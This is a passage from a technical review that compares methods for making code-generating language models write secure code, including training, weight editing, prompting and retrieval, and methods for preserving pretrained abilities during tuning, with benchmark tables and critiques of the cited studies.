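The analysers found no vulnerabilities in these programs, so hardening could only do harm. The rates overstate the net loss of working programs, because any change to a model or prompt makes some solved tasks fail and some failed tasks succeed, and the table counts only the new failures. Constrained decoding broke a third of CodeLlama's secure working programs, yet CodeLlama passed more tests overall than before.

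Some of the highest rates also come from models that solved few tasks to begin with. Mistral's percentages are consistent with a total of 69 programs, and StarCoder's with 19. Constrained decoding's worst result on insecure but working programs was 80 percent, also with StarCoder, which would match four programs out of five.

### Deleted functionality and irrelevant output

To find out why programs failed, Dai and colleagues read every case in which DeepSeek's code on BigCodeBench went from insecure and working to secure and broken. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

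| What they found | SVEN | SafeCoder | Constrained decoding | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code deleted | 52 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| Meaningless output | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Code for some other task | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Still vulnerable, but analysers missed it | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other faults, such as missing imports | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In 143 of the 183 cases, the vulnerable code was missing. One task asked for a function that creates a given number of text files in a directory, writes a random digit in each and resets the cursor to the start of each file. DeepSeek's original program passed every test but used the directory name without checking it, which could let an attacker write files elsewhere. With constrained decoding, the model wrote little more than the imports and the function's declaration. An analyser finds nothing wrong with that program because the program never touches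 a file. The meaningless output included text such as "task task task".

Deletion may be less common among broken programs in general. Dai and colleagues selected programs that had lost a vulnerability, so they were likely to find missing code. They did not sort the failures among programs that had been secure from the start, which were more numerous for this model.

Hardening sometimes introduced a vulnerability as well. When asked to copy a spreadsheet, Qwen originally wrote code that read the data and saved it to a new file. With constrained decoding, its code built a system command from the two file names, so a malicious file name could run other commands.

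*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji et al., 2026) also reports that 37 to 60 percent of the outputs that counted as secure under SVEN, SafeCoder or PromSec did not work. *RealSec-bench* (2026) reports that just adding general security guidelines to the prompt did not reliably prevent vulnerabilities and often led to code that did not compile.

### Editing weights and steering decoding

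Model editing directly changes a small part of a model's weights to try to alter one behaviour without affecting the rest. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three editing methods on six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 710 of the fix pairs collected for SVEN. UltraEdit calculates a change to one late layer without repeated training. DINM finds the neurons most involved in a behaviour and adjusts them. DEFER* stores the edits in an added module and switches them on or off at each token. For comparison, they also tested CoSec, which leaves the weights unchanged and uses a second, usually smaller, model to push each token choice toward safer code.

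Averaged over the six models and three temperatures, DINM raised the security rate by 7.5 points in the nine categories covered by the training data, UltraEdit by 4.5 and CoSec by 0.6. The study's summary reports a gain of 15 to 25 percent for editing, but its averages work out to relative gains of about 11 percent for DINM and 7 percent for UltraEdit. In 17 other categories, DINM and UltraEdit each raised the rate by about 3.5 points and CoSec by 2.5.

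Correctness comes from HumanEval, so the results in this table describe different programs. All of them are percentages at a temperature of 0.8.

| Model and method | Security rate | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 65.8 | 31.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CoSec | 73.9 | 33.8 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DINM | 75.2 | 12.6 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraEdit | 70.4 | 30.3 | 65.5 |
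| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, none | 80.5 | 79.3 | 95.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, CoSec | 76.7 | 75.1 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, DINM | 80.5 | 64.6 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, UltraEdit | 82.4 | 79.1 | 95.7 |
| CodeGen 6B, none | 68.0 | 14.0 | 29.7 |
| CodeGen 6B, CoSec | 71.6 | 10.6 | 24.7 |
| CodeGen 6B, DINM | 76.7 | 10.2 | 22.0 |
| CodeGen 6B, UltraEdit | 76.5 | 2.5 | 11.2 |

The same edit can reduce correctness much more in one model than in another. UltraEdit barely changed Qwen's correctness but eliminated most of CodeGen's. The security rates are also uncertain because they are based on so few scenarios. For Llama without hardening, the 95 percent confidence interval for the security rate runs from 50 to 81 percent.

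Comparisons with CoSec at low temperatures are unreliable because the temperature setting may not have taken effect in the CoSec runs. CoSec's scores hardly changed with temperature. For example, Qwen's pass@10 with CoSec was 96.7 percent at temperature 0.1 and 96.6 percent at 0.8, while without hardening it rose from 87.0 to 95.9 percent.

Sun and colleagues compare the methods overall using the harmonic mean of the security rate and pass@1. This mean can't replace the share of programs that are both secure and correct, because it can be higher than that share. If 90 percent of programs are secure and 80 percent are correct, the mean is 84.7 percent, but at most 80 percent of the programs can be both.

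They then tried to repair the damage from UltraEdit with a method called SafeEdit. It tunes the edited model on ordinary coding requests and penalises any movement of the edited weights away from their new values $\theta^e$:

$$L = L_{\text{code}} + \mu\,\lVert\theta_{\text{edit}} - \theta^e\rVert^2.$$

The SafeEdit study measured security and correctness together on CodeGuard+. The share of programs that were both secure and correct averaged 44.3 percent across eight models without hardening, 36.6 percent with CoSec and 50.3 percent with SafeEdit. All eight models improved with SafeEdit, which shows that hardening can come with a net gain in secure working programs. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the security edit, because SafeEdit also includes two passes over ordinary coding examples that the original models did not get. The study does not report CodeGuard+ results for either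 the edit or those examples alone.

### Telling the causes apart

Hardening can suppress a useful pattern, such as writing to a file that the caller names, because it often appears in vulnerable code. A programmer wants the model to keep the file operation and add a check, but a model can satisfy an analyser by leaving out both. The deleted code in DeepSeek's programs fits this explanation. If suppression is the only harm, the original solutions should reappear with more samples or without the hardening, as they mostly did in He and Vechev's HumanEval results. DINM's effect on Qwen looks similar, since pass@1 fell by 15 points but pass@10 fell by less than two.

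If these methods damage a model generally, it should also do worse at tasks unrelated to security. Few HumanEval problems involve databases, file paths or web pages, so a model that had only learned to avoid dangerous operations should still solve most of them. DINM cut Llama's pass@1 on HumanEval by more than half and its pass@10 by nearly half, and UltraEdit damaged CodeGen even more. SafeEdit restored much of the lost correctness, but its added examples could have taught the model to write correct code again, as with the infilling models that Ahmad and colleagues finetuned.

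A correct hardened program may also fail because the test is wrong. For SecCodePLT+, Dai and colleagues ran one reference solution on each test input and took its output as the right answer, although they also inspected the inputs and corrected faulty tests. If the task doesn't specify how to reject a dangerous path, a program that returns `None` could fail because the reference solution raises an error. In CodeGuard+, tests that check for a particular function call can reject a program that safely produces the same result without that call.

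Overly strict tests do not seem to explain much of the loss for DeepSeek on BigCodeBench. None of the five categories describes valid programs that failed such tests, and only 15 of the 183 cases fell under other faults. The problem could matter more on benchmarks with stricter tests. A fair test of the unsubscribe function would try both an ordinary address and a malicious one, and accept any program that removes the requested address and keeps every other user in both cases.

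## Methods that aim for code both secure and correct

Researchers have also tried methods other than SafeEdit to raise the share of programs that are both secure and correct. These methods change the training examples, the model's written reasoning, its weights or the text it is given when it generates code.

### Security examples inside ordinary tuning

SVEN's training loss has two conflicting parts, one that changes the model and one that holds it to its old predictions. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this conflict with SafeCoder, which trains the model to follow requests and write secure code in the same training run.

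Each security example has a request and two programs. In one, the request is for a function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure program calls `RSA.generate(bits=2048)`, and the vulnerable one asks for 1024 bits, which is shorter than experts recommend. The rest of the code is identical. SafeCoder gives each token a mask $m_t$, which is 1 where the two programs differ and 0 elsewhere, and uses the losses

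$$L_{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(o_t^{\text{sec}}), \qquad L_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m_t \log\big(1 - p(o_t^{\text{vul}})\big),$$

where each probability depends on the request and the preceding code. If the model gives the token for 1024 a probability of 0.7, that token adds 1.20 to the second loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds only 0.11. The shared code adds nothing, so SafeCoder doesn't penalise a correct ending for following a bad line, as Ren and colleagues found that DPO can.

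Removing the mask lowered StarCoder 1B's security rate from 92.1 to 79.9 percent and slightly raised its HumanEval score. The mask evidently did more to help the model learn security than to protect correctness.

He, Vero and colleagues searched 145 million GitHub commits, kept 465 security fixes, and added the 803 from SVEN. The table shows percentages for the base model before tuning, after ordinary instruction tuning, and after SafeCoder.

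| Model | Security rate | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 57.0 → 66.6 → 91.2 | 28.6 → 36.8 → 35.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5 → 63.1 → 89.6 | 27.2 → 35.2 → 33.7 |
| StarCoder 3B | 60.3 → 68.3 → 93.0 | 21.2 → 30.7 → 28.0 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 67.1 → 69.9 → 90.9 | 51.2 → 48.3 → 46.1 |

He, Vero and colleagues call this "security-for-free", though all six models they tested scored slightly lower on HumanEval, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, than after ordinary tuning. They also measured security and correctness on different programs.

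In *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) later ran the published SafeCoder versions of two models on CWEval, a set of 119 tasks with tests for both security and correctness. The secure-and-correct rate was 7.1 percent for the SafeCoder version of CodeLlama and 8.9 percent for its base model. For Mistral, the rates were 11.5 and 12.5 percent. These differences amount to one or two tasks and could be chance. Still, the large security gain that the original study measured did not produce more programs that were both secure and correct on CWEval, even though both SafeCoder models beat their base models by more than six points on HumanEval.

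Li, Rabbi and colleagues suspected that SafeCoder had too little data. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 15,600 secure programs from the public descriptions of 44 weakness categories, and tuned four base models on these programs.

| Model | CWEval, secure and correct | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 8.9 → 22.9 | 25.5 → 35.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.5 → 18.3 | 23.0 → 25.9 |
| CodeGen2 7B | 7.4 → 7.5 | 15.3 → 16.3 |
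| StarCoder 1B | 6.1 → 7.4 | 11.7 → 10.9 |

Security and correctness scores both clearly rose for CodeLlama and Mistral. But these gains are measured against untuned models, and in the SafeCoder study, ordinary instruction tuning alone added eight points to each model's HumanEval score. Without a comparison to such tuning, the gain in correctness is weak evidence about the effect of security training. The method can also reduce correctness, as when a version that used 856 pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs cut CodeGen2's HumanEval score to 8.1 percent.

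### Preference pairs that protect ordinary code

A model can learn a security fix and then apply it where it isn't needed. Suppose it learns to escape text for web pages, as in SVEN's training example, and then also escapes text in a command-line program. A user who types `a<b` will see `a&lt;b`.

*PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two sets of preference pairs. To build the security pairs, a language model rewrites ordinary programming requests so that they are likely to lead to code with a particular weakness. The model being trained answers them, a static analyser flags the vulnerable answers, and the model repairs its own code. In each pair, the repaired program is preferred to the vulnerable one.

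The usefulness pairs use the original, harmless request, with the ordinary program as the better response and the repaired program from the security pair as the worse one. The model therefore learns to escape text for the web page but not for the command line.

To select usefulness pairs, ProSec first trains on the security pairs alone and checks which ordinary answers become less likely as the secure ones become more likely. The table shows the results when Xu, Su and colleagues kept different shares of the available usefulness pairs. The figures are percentages from a sample of the test tasks.

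| Usefulness pairs kept | Vulnerable code | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| No ProSec training | 40.8 | 42.8 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| 30% | 27.5 | 42.1 |
| 70% | 25.6 | 45.1 |

Anyone who looked only at vulnerabilities would choose the 10 percent version, which had lost almost two thirds of its coding score.

The main experiments used two models that their developers had already tuned, Phi-3-mini and CodeLlama 7B. On PurpleLlama, a security benchmark, vulnerable code fell from 50.6 to 33.5 percent for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0 to 26.0 percent for CodeLlama. Scores on a multilingual version of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose from 32.4 to 34.2 percent for Phi-3-mini and from 24.9 to 29.0 percent for CodeLlama. The same kind of preference training on SafeCoder's data reduced vulnerable code less, to 44.7 percent for Phi-3-mini and 40.3 percent for CodeLlama. Two of three further models improved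 in both security and coding, while the third, Phi-4-mini, lost about a point on each of two coding tests.

These results are evidence that the trade-off between security and correctness is avoidable. They are stronger evidence than Secure-Instruct's because the models had already been instruction-tuned. They are not conclusive, because Xu, Su and colleagues don't report how often the code was both secure and correct. The same analyser also seems to have been used to select the training pairs and score the results. If so, the models may partly have learned to pass that analyser's checks.

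Without any further training, developers can have a model revise the code that an analyser flags. In a comparison on Phi-3-mini, this left more programs vulnerable than ProSec training did when limited to five rounds of revision (26.3 percent against 25.0 percent), but fewer when allowed up to ten (19.4 percent). Training saves the time and computation that those rounds take.

### Asking for secure code

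The simplest method is to add a sentence asking for secure code to the prompt. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) measured how this reminder affects models that reason before they answer. LiveCodeBench problems have little to do with security, so the reminder can't help much there and might distract the model. All figures are percentages, first without the reminder and then with it.

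| Model | LiveCodeBench | CWEval, secure and correct |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 73.1 → 69.0 | – |
| o3 | 59.4 → 52.3 | – |
| QwQ 32B | 59.4 → 57.6 | 48.2 → 54.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 53.2 → 54.4 | 46.9 → 41.8 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 52.0 → 46.2 | 29.6 → 31.1 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 53.8 → 52.3 | 40.8 → 45.7 |

With the reminder, five of the six models solved fewer ordinary problems. The study's text gives o3's loss as 6.2 points, but its table implies 7.1. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. On security tasks, the reminder helped three of the four models tested.

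Generic security reminders lower correctness in some models and raise it in others, so Wang, Mündler and colleagues put it too strongly when they write that such reminders "consistently degrade" correctness. In *DEEPGUARD*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a security prompt on smaller models that answer directly, and scored correctness on the security tasks. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, correctness rose from 80.9 to 84.4 percent and the secure-and-correct rate from 61.9 to 70.2. For the 3B version, correctness fell from 91.0 to 85.4 percent and the secure-and-correct rate from 69.6 to 62.3. One of two DeepSeek-Coder models rose on both measures and the other fell on both. A developer would have to test the prompt on the particular model.

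A security reminder can also lead the model to take the wrong precaution. When Wang, Mündler and colleagues asked QwQ for a function that greets a user by name on a web page, the model inserted the name without escaping it. With the reminder, it reasoned about security and then stripped the spaces from the ends of the name, which does not stop a malicious script.

### Training the model to think about security unprompted

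SecPI replaces the short reminder with a longer prompt, but uses it only to create training data. The researchers prompted a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, to name the weaknesses that might affect a task, draft the code, then check and revise the draft. They collected its reasoning and answers for 1,327 Python tasks in which a vulnerability was possible, then finetuned other models to produce the same reasoning and code from the task alone. The whole process cost less than $100 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Askell and colleagues had earlier used a similar method to move prompted behaviour into a model's weights.

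BaxBench, the second security benchmark in the table, requires models to write the complete server side of a web application. The models did so poorly at first that Wang, Mündler and colleagues trained them on the benchmark's format before measuring the baseline.

| Model | CWEval, secure and correct | BaxBench, secure and correct | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2 → 62.2 | 18.4 → 22.0 | 59.4 → 52.6 |
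| Qwen 32B, distilled | 46.9 → 54.1 | 15.7 → 17.3 | 53.2 → 55.3 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 29.6 → 37.1 | 7.3 → 9.3 | 52.0 → 45.0 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 40.8 → 49.2 | 8.1 → 10.1 | 53.8 → 55.3 |

The secure-and-correct rate rose in all eight comparisons. Two models also improved slightly on LiveCodeBench, while the other two lost about seven points.

The published figures imply that all four models also wrote fewer correct programs on both security benchmarks after training. Before training, 48.2 percent of QwQ's CWEval programs were secure and correct, and 57.5 percent of its correct programs were secure. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the share that were correct, about 84 percent. The same calculation gives 71 percent after training. The share that were both secure and correct rose by 14 percentage points, so training helped users who need secure code but left fewer usable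 programs for those who need only correct code.

QwQ could already do much of the security reasoning that SecPI brought out, but it often didn't until training made this the default. Its reasoning contained a security-related word in 45.5 percent of CWEval answers by default, 67.7 percent with the short reminder and 100 percent after SecPI. When the researchers used QwQ as its own teacher, its secure-and-correct rate still rose to 56.8 percent, and it lost 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench instead of 6.8.

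The prompt used to generate training data had to leave the teacher model to find the weakness in each task. Naming the exact weakness gave the best results in ordinary prompting, but the resulting reasoning made much worse training data. That reasoning treated the weakness as a given requirement, so it did not show how to find one.

### Adding and subtracting changes to the weights

SecVecCoder, which Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) describe in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, trains two copies of a model on SVEN's 803 pairs. One copy learns to prefer the secure programs and the other the vulnerable ones. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives two lists of changes, called task vectors. The final model is

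$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{sec}} - \theta\,\tau_{\text{vul}},$$

where $\theta$ sets how strongly to move away from the vulnerable copy.

Imagine a model with only two weights, $(1.0, 2.0)$. The secure copy ends at $(1.4, 2.3)$ and the vulnerable one at $(0.8, 2.3)$, so the task vectors are $(0.4, 0.3)$ and $(-0.2, 0.3)$. With $\theta = 1.5$ the final weights are

$$(1.0 + 0.4 + 0.3,\; 2.0 + 0.3 - 0.45) = (1.7,\; 1.85).$$

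The first weight moves further toward secure code than it did in the secure copy. The second weight had risen by the same amount in both copies, perhaps because both learned something useful from the code the programs share. The subtraction pushes it below its original value.

The two copies should differ mainly in security to limit this damage. Ordinary finetuning did this poorly, producing two vectors that pointed in broadly similar directions in all six models. Wang, Das and colleagues therefore used a preference loss that concentrates on the tokens where the two programs differ, much as SafeCoder's mask does. The resulting vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions for four models and were nearly unrelated for the other two.

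They tested the result on 17 CodeGuard+ scenarios from the nine weakness categories in the training data.

| Model | Correct | Secure and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 88.8 → 91.5 | 66.5 → 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.2 → 97.2 | 60.0 → 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 82.9 → 80.9 | 57.6 → 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 87.8 → 84.2 | 66.1 → 68.2 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 89.4 → 89.2 | 61.2 → 74.8 |
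| StarCoder2 7B | 88.2 → 88.4 | 58.2 → 70.6 |

Both scores rose clearly for the two Qwen models. For the 7B version, adding the secure vector alone brought correctness to 97.4 percent and the share of programs that were both secure and correct to 80.2 percent. Also subtracting the vulnerable vector raised that share to 96.0 percent, with almost no loss of correctness.

These scores are probably somewhat too high, because Wang, Das and colleagues chose $\theta = 1.5$ after comparing results on the same 17 scenarios. The study also has no ordinary coding benchmark, so a general loss of ability, like the one UltraEdit caused in CodeGen, could go unnoticed.

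### Using several layers of the model

A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers, and most hardening methods train on the output of the last one. Huang, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer of Seed-Coder 8B to detect vulnerable code. Vulnerabilities were easiest to detect in the middle-to-upper layers and harder to detect near the end, where processing shifts toward predicting the next token.

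DeepGuard uses learned weights to combine several of the model's upper layers, and feeds the result to a small network that scores each token's security from 0 to 1. Training pushes the average score of a secure program above that of its vulnerable counterpart by a set margin. One further loss trains the model to reproduce the secure code, and another penalises departures from the base model's predictions.

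DeepGuard also adjusts generation slightly. During training, it keeps a tally of which tokens occur more often in secure programs than in vulnerable ones, scaled to between −1 and 1. It scores the prompt once and adds $(1-\bar{s})$ times the tally to the model's raw score for each token, where $\bar{s}$ is the prompt's average security score. For a prompt that scores 0.4 and a token with a tally of 0.5, the addition is 0.3, which multiplies the token's odds by about 1.35. The weakness of this design is that a token gets the same adjustment throughout the program, whether or not it makes sense at that point.

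In CodeGuard+ scenarios, DeepGuard raised the secure-and-correct rate by 11 to 12 points for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, but by less than two points for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Correctness fell from 91.0 to 86.7 percent for the 3B Qwen model and rose from 80.9 to 83.2 percent for the 7B one, so only the 7B model clearly improved in both security and correctness. Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding did better than DeepGuard on the smallest model, with 76.5 percent against 68.8, but someone has to supply its constraints.

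### Looking up advice for each request

*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) used SafeCoder's collection of vulnerabilities and fixes as reference material instead of training data. GPT-4o summarised the fixes in each weakness category into guidelines and common causes. A separate program then cut each code example down to the statements related to the fix, so that unrelated code would not distract the model.

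Users rarely mention security risks when they ask for code, so RESCUE first has the model write a draft and describe what could go wrong. If the user asks for code that loads a configuration file, the draft might call `yaml.load()`, which can run commands hidden in the file. RESCUE searches its collection using the draft's function calls and the described risk, and finds a guideline that recommends `yaml.safe_load()`. The model then writes the final program with this guideline and a short example in its prompt.

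A match counts only if its score passes a threshold, so an ordinary request may get no security advice. This is a sensible response to the problem with fixed reminders, which go into every prompt even when the task has no security risk.

Shi and Zhang tested RESCUE with six models, including Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on 94 CodeGuard+ scenarios. The rate at which it produced code that was both secure and correct was on average 4.8 points higher than the second-best method's. The models kept 98.7 percent of their ability to write correct code on ordinary benchmarks, including BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. One competing method, in which several agents criticise the code, produced secure programs more often than RESCUE but had the lowest correctness of all the methods.

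RESCUE works with models whose weights are private, and a developer can cover a new weakness by adding documents. However, each request requires more generation because the model writes a draft and an analysis before the answer.

### Weaknesses absent from the training data

SafeCoder generalized poorly to kinds of vulnerability outside its training data. On these, the security rate barely moved for CodeLlama and Phi-2, fell from 61.4 to 57.4 percent for StarCoder 1B, and rose noticeably only for Mistral, from 57.7 to 67.4 percent.

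Wang, Das and colleagues tested SecVecCoder and DeepGuard on 12 scenarios in four categories that SVEN's pairs don't cover, such as unsafe file permissions. The table shows how often the generated code was both secure and correct.

| Model | No hardening | DeepGuard | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 73.3 | 70.3 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 36.7 | 37.0 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 57.5 | 39.0 | 82.3 |
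| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 51.3 | 48.7 | 68.7 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 44.2 | 36.0 | 56.7 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 46.7 | 29.3 | 48.7 |

SecVecCoder raised both security and correctness in all six models. This is better evidence for the method than its main results, because the researchers did not use these scenarios to choose $\theta$. But there are only 12 scenarios, so each is worth 8.3 points, and the highest score in the table corresponds to 11 successes.

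DeepGuard lowered the rate for five of the six models, although Huang, Liu and colleagues report that it generalises to new weaknesses. They based that claim on the share of correct programs that were secure, which doesn't reflect any loss of correctness. In the test by Wang, Das and colleagues, that share rose from 91 to 100 percent for the hardened DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, but the share of all its programs that were correct fell from 63 to 39 percent.

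SecPI also seems to help with weaknesses that were not covered in training. QwQ improved on tasks with memory errors after training only on injection flaws, and vice versa. The size of the effect is unclear, because one published table reports that 73.3 percent of programs were both secure and correct, but that 51.3 percent of correct programs were secure. The first figure can't be larger than the second, so the labels may be swapped.

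### How well repeated tests agree

Most comparisons between these methods come from researchers who are promoting one of them. The DeepGuard study (Huang, Liu and colleagues) and the SecVecCoder study (Wang, Das and colleagues) ran several of the same methods on the same models with closely related CodeGuard+ tests, so their results can be roughly checked against each other. Each cell gives the secure-and-correct rate from the DeepGuard study first and from the SecVecCoder study second.

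| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6, 66.5 | 61.9, 60.0 | 57.0, 57.6 |
| CoSec | 63.1, 63.5 | 64.1, 62.2 | 59.2, 59.8 |
| DeepGuard | 80.8, 80.5 | 73.4, 73.4 | 68.8, 69.6 |
| SVEN | 70.5, 75.8 | 61.1, 64.0 | 61.0, 49.4 |
| SafeCoder | 52.7, 77.9 | 67.4, 75.3 | 52.2, 69.4 |

The SecVecCoder study reproduced DeepGuard's results almost exactly, but its scores for SafeCoder differ from the first set of figures by 8 to 25 points, which is more than most of the gains that these studies report. The ranking also changes. SafeCoder trails DeepGuard on all three models in the first set of figures, but beats it on four of six models in the SecVecCoder study, by 0.2 to 10.6 points. SafeCoder mixes security data with ordinary instruction tuning, so its results may depend heavily on how each team set up that tuning.

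None of these studies covers a frontier model from 2026. The most recent OpenAI models they tested, o3 and o4-mini, date from 2025, and Wang, Mündler and colleagues tested only the security reminder on them. Outside researchers could already try a reminder or retrieval on the newest models.

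## Keeping pretrained abilities during tuning

ProSec preserved ordinary coding ability by adding training pairs about ordinary code, and SafeEdit did it by limiting how much the edited weights could change. Developers use both ideas in other kinds of tuning, along with low-rank updates, weight averaging and changes to the pretraining data. Researchers have tested most of these methods on text tasks, such as multiple-choice questions and translation, and much less often on code.

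### Mixing old data into the tuning

A developer can keep training a model on some of its pretraining data while tuning it. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT by adding a term to the reinforcement learning objective $J(\pi)$:

$$J_{\text{mix}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\log \pi(x)\big],$$

where $D$ is the pretraining data and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts. The model then gains from predicting ordinary text well, as it did in pretraining. The losses that this largely repaired were on text tasks, not coding.

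*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a toy model to show why supervised tuning needs old data. The model's output mixes an old behaviour with a new one, and $\beta$ is the old behaviour's share. If the tuning data contain only the new behaviour, the loss is lowest at $\beta = 0$, even though the model could represent the old behaviour perfectly. If a tenth of the data show the old behaviour, the loss is lowest at $\beta = 0.1$.

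Real pretraining data are too large and varied to sample this neatly, and many developers don't have the pretraining data for the models they tune. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) replayed up to four times as much old text as new tuning data, which still covered only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. On two of three text benchmarks, replay worked less well than averaging the model's weights from before and after tuning.

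A model can also learn a small sample of old data without keeping the broader ability that the sample was meant to preserve. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues taught a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to assign colours to points, each labelled with a word from one of several categories. They then trained it on reversed colours for words about positive emotions, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples with one food word to the new training data restored the right colours for that word, but mostly not for other foods. With five words from a category, the recovery began to spread to other words. If code is similar, including a few Python functions in the tuning data will do little to preserve a model's ability to write Rust.

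The best evidence on coding comes from ProSec, which mixed in preference pairs rather than pretraining data. The tuned model kept its coding score only when the mix included enough of these pairs.

### Limiting the distance from the starting model

A penalty on distance from the original model can apply to its weights or its predictions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested which kind of change better predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the digits explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained 34 to 58 percent. In language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent. This suggests that penalizing changes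 in predictions may limit forgetting better than penalizing changes in weights.

Azarbal and colleagues compared a KL penalty with data mixing. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on other subjects, using about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these examples into the training data did not help, and weighting them more heavily helped only at the expense of the new task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off. None of their experiments involved code.

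One likely reason is that a KL penalty uses more information from each example. Suppose a model could begin a check for duplicates with either a call to `set` or a loop. Mixing one solution into the tuning data teaches the model that solution, while the penalty also keeps the probability of the other close to what it was before tuning.

The penalty also makes any bad habits the starting model has, such as failing to handle empty lists, harder to train away. Lin and colleagues found the same trade-off on text, where penalties on weights or predictions reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. In code, SVEN preserved more correctness but lost control over security when its KL term was too strong. The two reinforcement learning experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether a KL penalty preserves variety.

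### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the kind of change that tuning can make. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W_{\text{tuned}} = W + c\,AB,$$

where $A$ has $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows, and $c$ is a fixed scale. The number $r$ is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16 the two thin matrices have 131,072 between them, or 0.8 percent as many. At rank 256 they have 12.5 percent as many.

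In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on about 110,000 programming questions and answers. After four passes over the data with LoRA, the model solved 35.8 percent of HumanEval problems at rank 16, 41.7 percent at rank 64 and 49.8 percent at rank 256. Full finetuning reached 49.7 percent after eight passes. The model tuned at rank 16 thus scored about 14 points lower than the one tuned at rank 256 on the skill that the tuning was meant to teach.

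The rank-256 model matched full finetuning on HumanEval and forgot less, as measured by three text tests of common sense and school science. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining training, barely reduced forgetting. When the researchers instead trained on 20 billion tokens of raw Python, even rank 256 scored only 22.4 percent on HumanEval, against 26.3 for full finetuning. It still forgot less, scoring 61.7 percent on the text tests against 54.5.

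In these experiments code was the new skill and text the old one, so they don't show whether LoRA protects coding abilities that a model already has. The closest evidence is a count of distinct programs among 50 attempts at each HumanEval problem. LoRA models wrote more distinct programs than fully finetuned models but fewer than the base model, among both correct and incorrect answers. However, the count treats two programs that differ only by a space as distinct. The extra variety also didn't help the rank-256 LoRA model solve more problems than the fully finetuned one at any number of attempts up to 256.

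*ASTRAIOS* (Zhuo, Zebaze and colleagues, 2024) compared seven tuning methods on coding tasks, using StarCoder models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. Full finetuning generally gave the best results, and LoRA usually offered the best balance between results and training resources. In the largest model, LoRA trained about 0.1 percent as many weights as full finetuning. The comparison shows how well each method teaches new coding tasks, but not how much pretrained ability it preserves.

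### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Shenfeld and colleagues' main experiments compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained an already tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings for each method. When models scored equally on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics.

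Their explanation concerns where the training answers come from. Suppose a model writes correct program A 40 percent of the time, correct program B 10 percent, and wrong programs the other 50 percent. Reinforcement learning samples programs from the model and reinforces those that pass, so ideally the model ends up writing A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. Its KL divergence from the starting model, in the same direction as the earlier penalty, is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Now suppose a supervised data set contains only B. A model that learns it perfectly always writes B, and its divergence is $\log 10$, or 2.30. Both tuned models always write correct programs, but the supervised one has moved much further from the starting model.

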